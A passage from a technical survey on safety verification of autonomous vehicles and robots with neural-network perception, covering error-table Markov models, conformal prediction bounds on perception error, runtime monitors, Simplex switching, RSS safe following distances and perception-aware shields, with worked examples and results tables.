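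In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divide the TaxiNet images into bright and dark groups and build a table for each. The network classifies heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. In dark images, it classifies a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left more often (621 times) than it classifies it correctly (499 times). The controller responds by turning right, so these errors tend to push the aircraft in the same direction.

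A scenario in their method is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. For each scenario they calculate b, the probability of failure from every starting state, and A, the probabilities of ending in each state without having failed. Two scenarios in sequence then have the combined values

b = b₁ + A₁b₂ and A = A₁A₂

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario or, if it survives that, in the second. Software has to analyse each scenario only once, and engineers can then combine the scenarios in any order by multiplying matrices.

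The table below shows the failure probabilities for two scenarios of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts as described with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the analysis assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
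| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled table | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

From a centred start, the pooled table overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not learn that restricting the system to good light removes most of the risk.

In the pooled row, the light is redrawn at every step, so comparing it with runs in constant light gives a rough check on the effect of persistence. The heading accuracies imply that about 57 per cent of the images were dark. If the same share of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, the risk from a centred start would be at most 33 per cent, close to the pooled 30.7 per cent. The persistence of light therefore hardly changes the average risk over 40 steps here, although it matters a great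 deal for any particular run. Other lasting causes of error, such as worn paint, may behave differently, and the method still draws errors independently within each scenario.

Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting conditions from which every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and in which every aircraft that survives is again within the set. The probability of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

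1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

They prove this with ε = 0.01 for bright scenarios alone, so the probability of a failure in a run of ten is at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios they use ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 per cent after only five. That bound is valid but too weak to support a safety claim.

The same method can treat sections of road as scenarios. In a simplified model of a small racing car that senses the track with lidar, the probability of failure was up to 34 per cent for four left turns in a row, compared with 7 per cent for four right turns.

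### The size of the bins and the mix of conditions

Watson and colleagues' model divides position into bins 3.2 metres wide and heading into bins of about 23 degrees. The method assumes the network errs equally often throughout a bin, though an aircraft near a bin's edge is probably harder to classify. A single turn also moves the modelled aircraft into a neighbouring bin, however far it really travels in that time. The probabilities are therefore not rates per trip or per hour, and Watson and colleagues advise taking them "with a grain of salt".

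Narrower bins would represent the motion better but need far more data. Five positions and three headings give 15 states, with about 740 TaxiNet images per state on average. Using 30 positions and 30 headings would give 900 states with about 12 images each, too few to estimate even common errors well. Păsăreanu and colleagues made better use of their images by treating position and heading errors as independent. That would understate the risk if the same bad image tends to cause both.

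The computed risk depends on the mix of conditions in the data, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume will be the same in operation. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu describes the result for unrepresentative data as an average-case analysis and argues that a system should be safe at least in that case. This is a sensible minimum. A chain that shows a 7 per cent risk of leaving the taxiway is a good reason to stop, but a low figure is much weaker evidence of safety. Separate tables remove the need to know the mix, though someone still has to list the conditions and collect data for each. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by analysing TaxiNet without any probabilities for its errors.

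### Designing a controller around the errors

A table of errors can also help to design the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, DeepDECS. Its main example is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints while another machine moves nearby. At each waypoint, a neural network uses the other machine's position and movement to predict whether the two will collide, and the controller decides whether to wait or go on.

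DeepDECS makes one confusion matrix for predictions that pass a check and another for those that fail it. The simplest check is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80 per cent. Of 49,000 test cases, 28,843 passed. Calinescu and colleagues assume that a nearby machine is on a collision course a quarter of the time. Combining this assumption with their counts gives the following probabilities.

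| Network's prediction | Confidence check | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Passed | 82% |
| Collision | Failed | 46% |
| No collision | Failed | 10% |
| No collision | Passed | 2% |

A controller that receives only the prediction has to treat the first two cases alike. If it also receives the result of the check, it can wait in the first case and take more risk in the second.

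The software tries probabilities of waiting from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, in each of the four cases, which makes 14,641 possible controllers. For each one, PRISM calculates the chance of a journey without a collision and the expected travel time. DeepDECS discards every controller with less than a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, then keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and time.

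Adding a second check, for local robustness, gave better combinations of safety and speed than either check alone, but worse than perfect perception would allow. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as if the network were always right. These controllers typically performed differently from what was predicted, because the network was right in only 78 per cent of cases without a collision course and 91 per cent of cases with one.

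They prove that an additional check can never make the best available controller worse, because the design process can ignore a useless check and can even use one that is consistently wrong. But the proof assumes that the probabilities in the table are correct. The model also draws a new situation and a new prediction error after each wait, so a network that keeps misjudging the same slow machine could cause more collisions than the model predicts.

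*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a method that responds to changing conditions by updating the network and designing a new controller while the robot is operating. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes another use of DeepDECS, in a car that may prompt its driver to take over. A network predicts how quickly the driver would respond, and the controller decides when to issue an alert.

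### Reading the table and reading the chain

TaxiNet's two tables contain 34 numbers, 25 for position and 9 for heading, and anyone who has evaluated a classifier can read them. Readers can see at once that the network is weaker when the aircraft points right, and they can check claims against the counts. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network does not mistake left for right, but their position table contains eight such errors in about 6,000 images taken moderately left or right of the centre line.

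The chain is much harder to follow. Each of its probabilities combines entries from both tables with the controller's rules, and nine moves allow up to 19,683 sequences of commands. The final result does not show which sequences matter.

For three moves, engineers can still work out by hand how the aircraft comes to leave the taxiway. About 99 per cent of the 0.9 per cent risk comes from a single sequence. The network first reports a straight aircraft as pointing left, so the controller turns it to the right. Further errors then make the controller go straight on twice in a row when it should turn back, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway on the right. A designer can see from this sequence, but not from the 0.9 per cent figure, that the network's recognition of heading needs improvement. For longer runs, engineers would need software to extract the most likely sequences, and someone would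 have to translate them back into events on a taxiway.

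## Bounding perception errors with conformal prediction

Bounding the size of perception errors can take less data than building an error table, which requires enough images to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs. Conformal prediction uses a list of past errors to calculate a bound that has a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing the next error. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Reachability analysis can then treat each percept as the true value plus an unknown error within that bound.

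### Ninety-nine errors and a 95 per cent bound

Suppose testers make 99 separate drives and pick one image at random from each. For each image they record how far the network's estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre is from the truth, then sort these 99 calibration errors from smallest to largest. With n errors and an allowed miss probability α, the bound is the error with rank

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

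where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, r is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 14 centimetres, the bound is 14 centimetres.

This works because, if the errors from all 100 drives are sorted from smallest to largest and no two are equal, the error from the hundredth drive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It stays within the bound exactly when it takes one of the first 95, which has a probability of 95 per cent.

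The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. Independent drives in the same conditions satisfy this, but consecutive frames from one drive are too alike to do so. The argument works however inaccurate the network is, because a worse network gets a larger bound. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee always holds but may be useless if the bound is too loose.

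The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new drives. The share of future errors within the bound varies from one set of 99 calibration errors to another, following a beta distribution given by Angelopoulos and Bates, here with parameters 95 and 5. The share usually lies between 90 and 98 per cent, and has a 44 per cent chance of being below 95. A tester who wants confidence in the bound from a particular set can choose a larger error from the list. Choosing the 98th smallest gives 96 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of future errors will stay within the bound.

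### From a bound to a reachable set

Write z*(x) for the true values that the network should report in state x, and η for the bound. With f for the dynamics and g for the controller, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(z*(x(t)) + v(t))), with |v(t)| ≤ η

The analysis allows the error v to take any value within the bound at every step. A run therefore stays inside the computed reachable sets with at least the probability that all its errors stay within the bound. This is a substitution proof in which data determine the size of the set of allowed errors.

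*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a more common use of conformal prediction, which is to enlarge a reachable set already estimated from data. If conformal prediction bounds the perception error instead, the analysis can use the known equations of motion.

A simplified example shows how η affects the reachable set. Suppose that at each step a controller moves a car towards the lane centre by half its reported distance from the centre. If the true distance is at most r, then after one step it is at most (r + η)/2. With repeated steps, this limit approaches η, whatever the starting distance. An error bound of 10 centimetres therefore leads to a reachable set that extends 10 centimetres either side of the centre, and a bound of 40 centimetres leads to one four times as wide.

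Suppose the errors reach 40 centimetres on one stretch of road prone to glare, and 10 centimetres elsewhere. A single bound for all states has to be 40 centimetres, so the reachable set is too wide on the rest of the road.

A separate bound for each time step helps only if all cars reach the stretch with glare at about the same time. If some enter it at step 20 and others at step 40, and each takes ten steps to cross, the bound has to be large from step 20 to step 50, three times as long as any one car spends there. A bound that depends on position is large only on the stretch. Once the car has left it, the bound falls from 40 centimetres to 25 and then 17.5.

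### What a whole-trajectory claim costs

For a safety claim, the bound must hold throughout a run. The simplest way to ensure this is to score each calibration run by its largest error and apply the ranking rule to the scores. Each run then counts once, so it does not matter that its frames resemble each other. But this gives a single bound for the whole run, determined by the part of the road where errors are largest.

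If m parts of a run have separate bounds, the allowed miss probability α must be split among them. With an equal split, each bound may fail with probability α/m, and by the addition rule the chance that any of them fails is at most α. The ranking rule gives a finite bound only if the number of runs, n, is at least m/α − 1. With fewer runs, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, and the bound is infinite.

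| Bounds | Minimum runs for a 95% claim | Minimum runs for a 99.9% claim |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole run | 19 | 999 |
| One for each of 7 regions | 139 in each region | 6,999 in each region |
| One for each of 90 time steps | 1,799 | 89,999 |

At these minimum numbers, each bound is the largest error observed, so one unusual run can determine it. A 95 per cent claim also allows one run in 20 to break a bound, and it does not limit the error in those runs.

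Cleaveland and colleagues (2024) give each time step a weight and score each run by its largest weighted error, which avoids dividing the confidence over time steps. They then convert the resulting bound into a separate bound for each step. Steps with typically small errors get small bounds. The next two papers compare their results against this time-based method.

### Letting the bound depend on the state

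Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into regions and calculate a bound on perception error for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. They expect errors to depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed, whenever that speed occurs.

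In a longer paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) also let the regions have unequal shares of the allowed miss probability. Suppose five regions share 5 per cent. If errors hardly vary in four of them, raising the confidence there barely enlarges the bounds. Those four could take 0.25 per cent each, which leaves 4 per cent for the region with erratic errors and allows a smaller bound there. The shares still add up to 5 per cent, so the claim for the whole run is unchanged.

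A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, chooses the borders and the shares. Each candidate is a list of straight cuts through the state space together with the shares for the resulting boxes. The program begins with 1,000 random candidates and scores each by

Σ γᵗ wᵢ ηᵢ

The sum runs over all recorded states. For a state recorded at step t in region i, ηᵢ is the region's bound and wᵢ is the number of recorded states in that region. A large bound therefore adds more to the sum in a region the system visits often. The factor γ, 0.9 in one case study, gives more weight to early steps, because excess width at the start grows during the rest of the analysis. The program keeps the better half of the candidates and replaces the other half by combining pairs of those it kept and making random changes. It repeats this for 100 generations.

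Geng, Waite and colleagues calculate the final bounds on runs that the search did not use. This separation is necessary because the search picks borders that make the errors in its own runs look small, so new runs would no longer be exchangeable with those runs.

The resulting model is easy to read. Dividing one dimension into seven regions takes six cuts and seven bounds, or 13 numbers, compared with 280 for the coarsest lane-keeping model of Hsieh and colleagues. An assessor can see where perception is poor, but not why.

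### Branches and how to merge them

If a reachable set crosses a border, the software must split it and track each part with its own bound. The parts can split again at later steps, and if every part split in two at each step, there would be 1,024 branches after ten. Some controllers also cause branching. For example, one that always steers fully left or fully right produces two branches whenever the percept could lead to either.

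Geng, Waite and colleagues set a maximum number of branches. When a step produces more, a clustering program groups branches whose centres are close together, and the analysis replaces each group with one set that contains all its members. Merging overlapping intervals such as 0 to 4 and 1 to 5 adds no new values, but merging 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 adds everything between 1 and 4. An unsafe state among the added values could cause a false alarm, but the analysis remains sound.

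Deleting a branch that lies entirely inside another does not loosen the bounds. In Waite and colleagues' tests with seven regions, deleting such branches reduced the average computing time from 11,605 seconds to 5,249 without enlarging the widest set. A version that also enlarged some branches so that they would contain others took 3,096 seconds but made the widest set a third wider.

### Two case studies

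Mountain Car is a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true speed. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and kept half for testing. The table compares reachable sets for a 95 per cent claim, with equal shares for the regions.

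| Bounds | Sum of set widths over 90 steps | Widest set | Computing time | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.07 | 0.203 | 100 hours | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Time-based, best of four versions | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the total width was 21 per cent smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the analysis took five times as long. With two or three regions, the results were worse than with time-based bounds. Unequal shares reduced the total by at most 4 per cent, and made no difference with seven regions. The 94.2 per cent in the last row is consistent with the guarantee, because a difference of this size can easily arise by chance in 2,000 test runs.

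Waite and colleagues also tried a single bound for all states. The widest set was then 0.939 units wide, more than half the length of the 1.8-unit track. A set that wide would be useless for most safety claims.

The other case study is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. Its errors are concentrated near the corner. Geng, Waite and colleagues divided the car's position into up to nine regions and allowed up to 300 branches. The gain over time-based bounds almost disappears here, with a total set area of 2.456 square metres for nine regions and 2.469 for the best time-based bounds. In the nine-region analysis, the car stayed at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, about a centimetre more than in any time-based version. The analysis took 212.5 hours, compared with 195.5.

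The regional bounds may still be looser than necessary. They contained 97.5 per cent of the test runs against a target of 95 per cent, probably because the addition rule assumes that failures in different regions never occur in the same run. If a run breaks several bounds, the rule counts it several times.

The maximum number of branches affected the racing results more than the choice between regions and time steps.

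| Maximum branches | Total area of sets | Guaranteed distance from walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 hours |

Using more than 100 branches made the sets smaller but did not change the guaranteed distance. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before there are enough branches to require much merging. An engineer who only needs to show that the car misses the walls could stop at 100 and finish in half the time.

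### Controllers that produce no percept

Some neural networks turn an image directly into a steering or braking command, so there is no position estimate whose error could be bounded. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) handles such controllers by training small networks to imitate them. These networks take the true state as input instead of an image, and existing tools can compute their reachable sets. Conformal prediction then bounds the difference between the imitation and the original controller.

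They measured the gap between the two controllers in two ways. In the first, they compared the paths that the controllers produce from the same start and widened the finished reachable set by the bound on the distance between the paths. In the second, they compared the controllers' actions and added the bound on the difference to the action at every step of the analysis. Each starting region had 60 calibration runs, so the 95 per cent bound was the third-largest gap among them.

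On three simulated tasks (a pendulum, Mountain Car and a pole balanced on a cart), the path method verified 79, 72 and 75 per cent of the starting cells that were safe in simulation. The action method verified 41, 27 and 72 per cent, probably because its allowances for error at each step accumulate. Conformal prediction without reachability analysis verified 66, 47 and 67 per cent. Using several small networks, each for its own part of the starting states, helped considerably on the pendulum, where the path method verified only 47 per cent with a single network.

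At least 97.9 per cent of the cells that either method declared safe were safe in simulation. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues claim more than their proof supports, however. They state a theorem that gives 95 per cent confidence that the whole set declared safe is safe, but each bound covers only one new run from a random start in its region, not every run from that region. They also do not divide the 5 per cent chance of error among the regions. If 64 independent bounds each held with probability 95 per cent, all 64 would hold only about 4 per cent of the time. A claim about a single random run needs no such division, because each run starts in only one region.

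### When the calibration runs stop being representative

Calibration runs have to come from the same closed loop as the runs the guarantee covers. If testers calibrate the network while a human driver keeps the car near the lane centre, then steer using the network's estimates, an early error can carry the car to a position the human never visited. The network may make larger errors there and push the car further from the centre.

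Regional bounds reduce this problem but do not remove it. A new controller may visit a difficult region more often without changing the network's accuracy on any one image there. But a run's score is the network's largest error in the region during that run, so a controller that stays there longer gives the network more chances to exceed the bound. An engineer who changes the controller therefore needs new calibration runs. Waite and colleagues leave to future work both runs from a different controller and the step from simulation to the real system.

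In both papers on regional bounds, the Mountain Car network was trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones to show that the method works on images unfamiliar to the network. It works because the calibration images were blurred in the same way. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would no longer have applied. Angelopoulos and Bates describe variants of conformal prediction for data whose distribution shifts or drifts.

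### Average coverage and rare states

Even with representative data, the failures can all occur in one group or condition. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that achieves its promised 90 per cent coverage by always being right for 90 per cent of people and always wrong for the rest. Similarly, if one drive in 20 takes place at dusk, a 95 per cent bound could fail on every drive at dusk. Dividing the road into regions would not reveal this, because dusk is a condition of the environment, not a position of the car. Engineers can calibrate separately for dusk, but no method can guarantee the same coverage for every possible input without further assumptions.

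The choice of starting states can hide the same problem. Waite and colleagues calibrated on starts from the whole range but computed the set sizes in their comparison only for starts in the middle fifth. If every run that broke a bound started in that fifth, a quarter of the runs from it would break a bound.

Rare states also have too little data for a useful bound. If one run in 20 enters a region, 1,500 calibration runs supply only about 75 visits, and a seven-region claim with equal shares needs 139. An engineer could make the bound finite by counting the other runs as having no error in the region. But the claim would then be that at most 0.7 per cent of all runs enter the region and exceed its bound, which allows one in seven of the runs that enter the region to exceed the bound.

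If a region contains no recorded states, Geng, Waite and colleagues merge it with the neighbour that has the smallest bound. New runs should seldom enter that region, so the overall probability can still hold if the final bounds come from separate runs. But the smallest bound is the most optimistic choice for a region where nobody has tested the network. If a gust of wind or an evasive manoeuvre could take the vehicle there, testers should start some calibration runs in that region.

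## Leaving perception unmodelled and checking it during operation

The methods so far all model the camera and network, but engineers can also leave perception out of the model. They then assume that the network could report anything and work out which reports the rest of the system can tolerate. Nobody can prove that the network will never produce a report the system cannot tolerate, so software has to check the network's output during operation and intervene when a report is dangerous.

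### The weakest assumption

In their work on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues split TaxiNet into two parts. One contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, which engineers can model. The other contains the camera and the network, about which the analysis assumes nothing. The weakest assumption, A, is the condition on the camera and network that is just strong enough for safety:

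the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy A

A stronger condition would also guarantee safety, but it would reject some networks that are safe in the loop.

Their smallest model has three bins for position (left, centre and right, each about 5.3 metres wide) and three for heading (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible percepts. They first check that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception, since any failure there is the controller's fault. They then compute the assumption in five steps:

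1. Combine the models of the controller and the motion, and mark as an error every move that takes the aircraft off the taxiway or turns it too far.
2. Trace each error back to the last percept that could have prevented it, and forbid that percept in that situation.
3. Merge situations that look the same to whoever will check the assumption. If any of the merged situations is an error, treat them all as errors.
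4. Allow every sequence of events that the controller and aircraft can never produce, because it can do no harm.
5. Remove the errors. What remains is the assumption.

If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for three of the nine percepts. The network can therefore safely mistake the position for "centre" or the heading for "straight", but not both at once. When the aircraft is centred and straight, all nine percepts are acceptable, because no single command can take it off the taxiway.

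Each of these rules can serve as a test condition, like a perception contract, but the method derives it without any data from the network. The rules allow some incorrect answers. The percentages that follow are based on the error rates in the published code, which treats position and heading errors as independent. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network gets both numbers right in 31 per cent of images and gives an acceptable answer in 74 per cent. When the aircraft is on the left and pointing left, the network again gets both right in 31 per cent of images, but gives an acceptable answer in 97 per cent.

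### The assumption as a monitor

The rules refer to the aircraft's true position, which is not available during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to the percepts. They use it as a runtime monitor that aborts the run when the network produces a forbidden percept.

| Position bins | States in the model of controller and motion | States in the assumption | Computing time |
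|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

The assumption is small because it is a copy of the aircraft's motion. Its size is always three times the number of position bins, minus two, which is the number of combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. It starts from a known position, calculates from each percept which command the controller will give, and uses those commands to calculate where the aircraft must be.

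Dead reckoning fails if the aircraft does not move exactly as modelled. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* models a similar aircraft with a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator turns "go straight" into a turn. In the three-bin model, the aircraft might then be on the left and pointing left, where only a right turn is safe, or on the right and pointing right, where only a left turn is safe. No percept is acceptable in both cases, so a monitor that receives only percepts would have to stop the aircraft almost immediately. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that such an assumption can be empty, and suggest that other sensors could sometimes supply the true position.

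A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks either safety limit with the monitor in place. It also showed that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. Calculated from the published error rates, the chance of an abort is 15 per cent within three percepts and 49 per cent within ten. As with the earlier Markov chains, these figures are not rates per trip.

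In this model, the monitor aborts only runs that would otherwise have failed, so 15 and 49 per cent are also the chances of failure without it. The monitor makes a poor network safe but not useful, because the aircraft still rarely completes a long run.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor can hand control to a simpler controller instead of aborting. This is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to test new controllers on critical systems and to update control software while it was running. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

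Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. The monitor checks the distance d every Δ seconds. Between checks, the complex controller may do anything, including accelerate at the car's maximum rate a. The simple controller only brakes, at rate b. The monitor may leave the complex controller in charge if

d ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached. At 20 metres per second, with Δ = 0.1 seconds, a = 3 and b = 6 metres per second squared, the condition is

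d ≥ 2 + 0.015 + 34.3 ≈ 36.4 metres

The car's present braking distance is 33.3 metres, but a monitor that waited until the obstacle was that close could switch up to 3 metres too late. If the condition holds at one check, the car can still stop in time at the next, and repeating this argument from check to check shows that it never hits the obstacle.

The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, calls this the main attraction of such architectures for learned components that change often. It also argues that nobody had stated precisely when this separation holds, and that a widely used way to certify these systems violates the conditions.

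The proof assumes that d is correct. If the sensor may overstate the distance by up to 5 metres, the monitor has to switch 5 metres earlier, at a reading of 41.4 metres. If d comes from a network that has overlooked the obstacle, no switching distance helps. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that need machine learning to perceive their surroundings from guards that do not. A conventional navigation system can check that a drone stays inside a permitted block of airspace, whatever its learned controller does. A guard for a self-driving car usually has to rely on learned perception to locate other road users, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a guard impossible to assure fully, even if its code is verified.

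### A safe distance from the car ahead

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), extends this calculation to a car ahead that is also moving. In the notation of *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), slightly simplified, the smallest safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

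or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time and then brakes at b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. For a stationary obstacle, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the Simplex condition, with ρ in place of Δ.

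Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, a = 3, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8. Then

d_min = 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 metres

If the gap is smaller than this, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car has to make a "proper response", which here means braking at b_min or harder. It doesn't need to predict what the driver in front will do, because the formula allows for the front car braking as hard as the model permits.

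The result depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the two cars. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to 43 metres. If the front car hits a barrier and stops instantly, it breaks the assumption about b_max, and the rear car would have needed 49 metres. An engineer could always require 49 metres, but other drivers would often move into a gap that long.

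When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both have to respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies parts of RSS, calculates the safe distance by assuming that both cars behave as badly as possible during the reaction time and that each then makes a proper response. If the other driver does not brake, the guarantee no longer applies. RSS aims to ensure that the car does not cause an accident, which is weaker than ensuring that it is never in one. The weaker aim is sensible on a public road, where no car can avoid every collision alone, but a passenger may well care more about the stronger one.

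### Shields that allow for perception errors

A shield checks each action a controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. If perception is uncertain, the shield has to check actions against more than one possible state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses conformal prediction to turn the perception network's output into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. Sometimes no action meets this condition, and the system gets stuck.

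The study used 5,500 images from a simulated robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft, and calculated the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps. The shield generally made failures less likely than one that trusted the network's single answer. With sets that aimed for 95 per cent coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs. At 99 or 99.5 per cent, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer. Some of the reduction in failures at these settings came from runs that ended early because the robot was stuck. The study does not specify what a stuck system should do. It also does not prove the guarantee under imperfect perception, because the calibration images did not come from runs with the shield in place.

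*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also uses the history of percepts. Its shield estimates how likely each state is and updates the estimate after every action and percept. The network's error rates are measured on a limited number of labelled images, so the shield uses a range for each rate and accounts for every estimate that the ranges permit.

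In their worked example, an action is safe in only one of two states. Before the next percept, the probability of that state is between 40 and 60 per cent. The percept that arrives has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the safe state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the other. The lowest possible probability of the safe state is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54 per cent

and the highest is 87 per cent. If the shield requires at least 60 per cent, it blocks the action. With the middle of each range the probability would have been 73 per cent, and the shield would have allowed it. More labelled images would narrow the ranges, so some of the caution reflects a lack of data and not a danger on the taxiway.

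The error rates are specific to each state, so they remain valid when a new controller visits the states in different proportions, a change that can invalidate a conformal guarantee. A change in the light or the camera can still make the rates invalid if it moves them outside their ranges. The calculation is also too slow for the largest models that Scarbro and Mangal tried, so for those they use a faster version based on sampling, which does not have the same guarantee.

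### Running a perception contract backwards

A perception contract refers to the true state, which is unknown during operation, so engineers have to invert it. For a percept y, the inverse lists every state in which the contract would allow y:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

Suppose a contract allows the network to report between 80 and 130 per cent of the true distance to the car ahead. If the network reports 26 metres, the true distance is between 26/1.3 = 20 metres and 26/0.8 = 32.5 metres, so a cautious controller should act as if the car were 20 metres away.

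*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* describes a test of this idea on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter used its camera to find a landing pad and had to switch off its motors within a target zone 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Sun, Yang and Mitra trained a small network on 5,000 measurements to turn each estimate of the pad's position into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit inside the target zone, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, compared with one of ten runs when it relied on the first measurement. By the formula for clean runs, ten successes show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

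The ellipsoids were tight, which made them useful but sensitive to changes in conditions. The true position fell outside them in 0.19 per cent of tests under the camera settings used in training. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay between the camera and the position sensor, that rate rose to as much as 11.05 per cent. A looser contract would have tolerated more delay but required more repeated measurements.

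In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra apply the idea to a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another car. Their software finds the riskiest state in the inverse set, excluding states from which it may be impossible to save the car, and gives the controller the percept that would be correct in that state. They prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the inverse set and any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones.

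The second condition is reasonable for distance, because braking hard enough for a gap of 20 metres is also hard enough for 30. It is harder to satisfy for steering, because a correction that keeps a car near the left edge in its lane could push a car near the right edge out. The proof therefore guarantees little if the inverse set includes positions on both sides of the lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their measure of risk by trial and error.

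They trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, to predict the state directly from the percept, rather than inverting an existing contract. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of states and percepts from three hours of simulated driving. On data not used for training, the true state was in the predicted set 91.2 per cent of the time.

The tests covered three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, 54 scenarios in all. With exact positions, the car was safe in every scenario. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather and left its lane or hit the car ahead in the other 45. The controllers already used the RSS formula for emergency braking, but they applied it to the distances the networks estimated.

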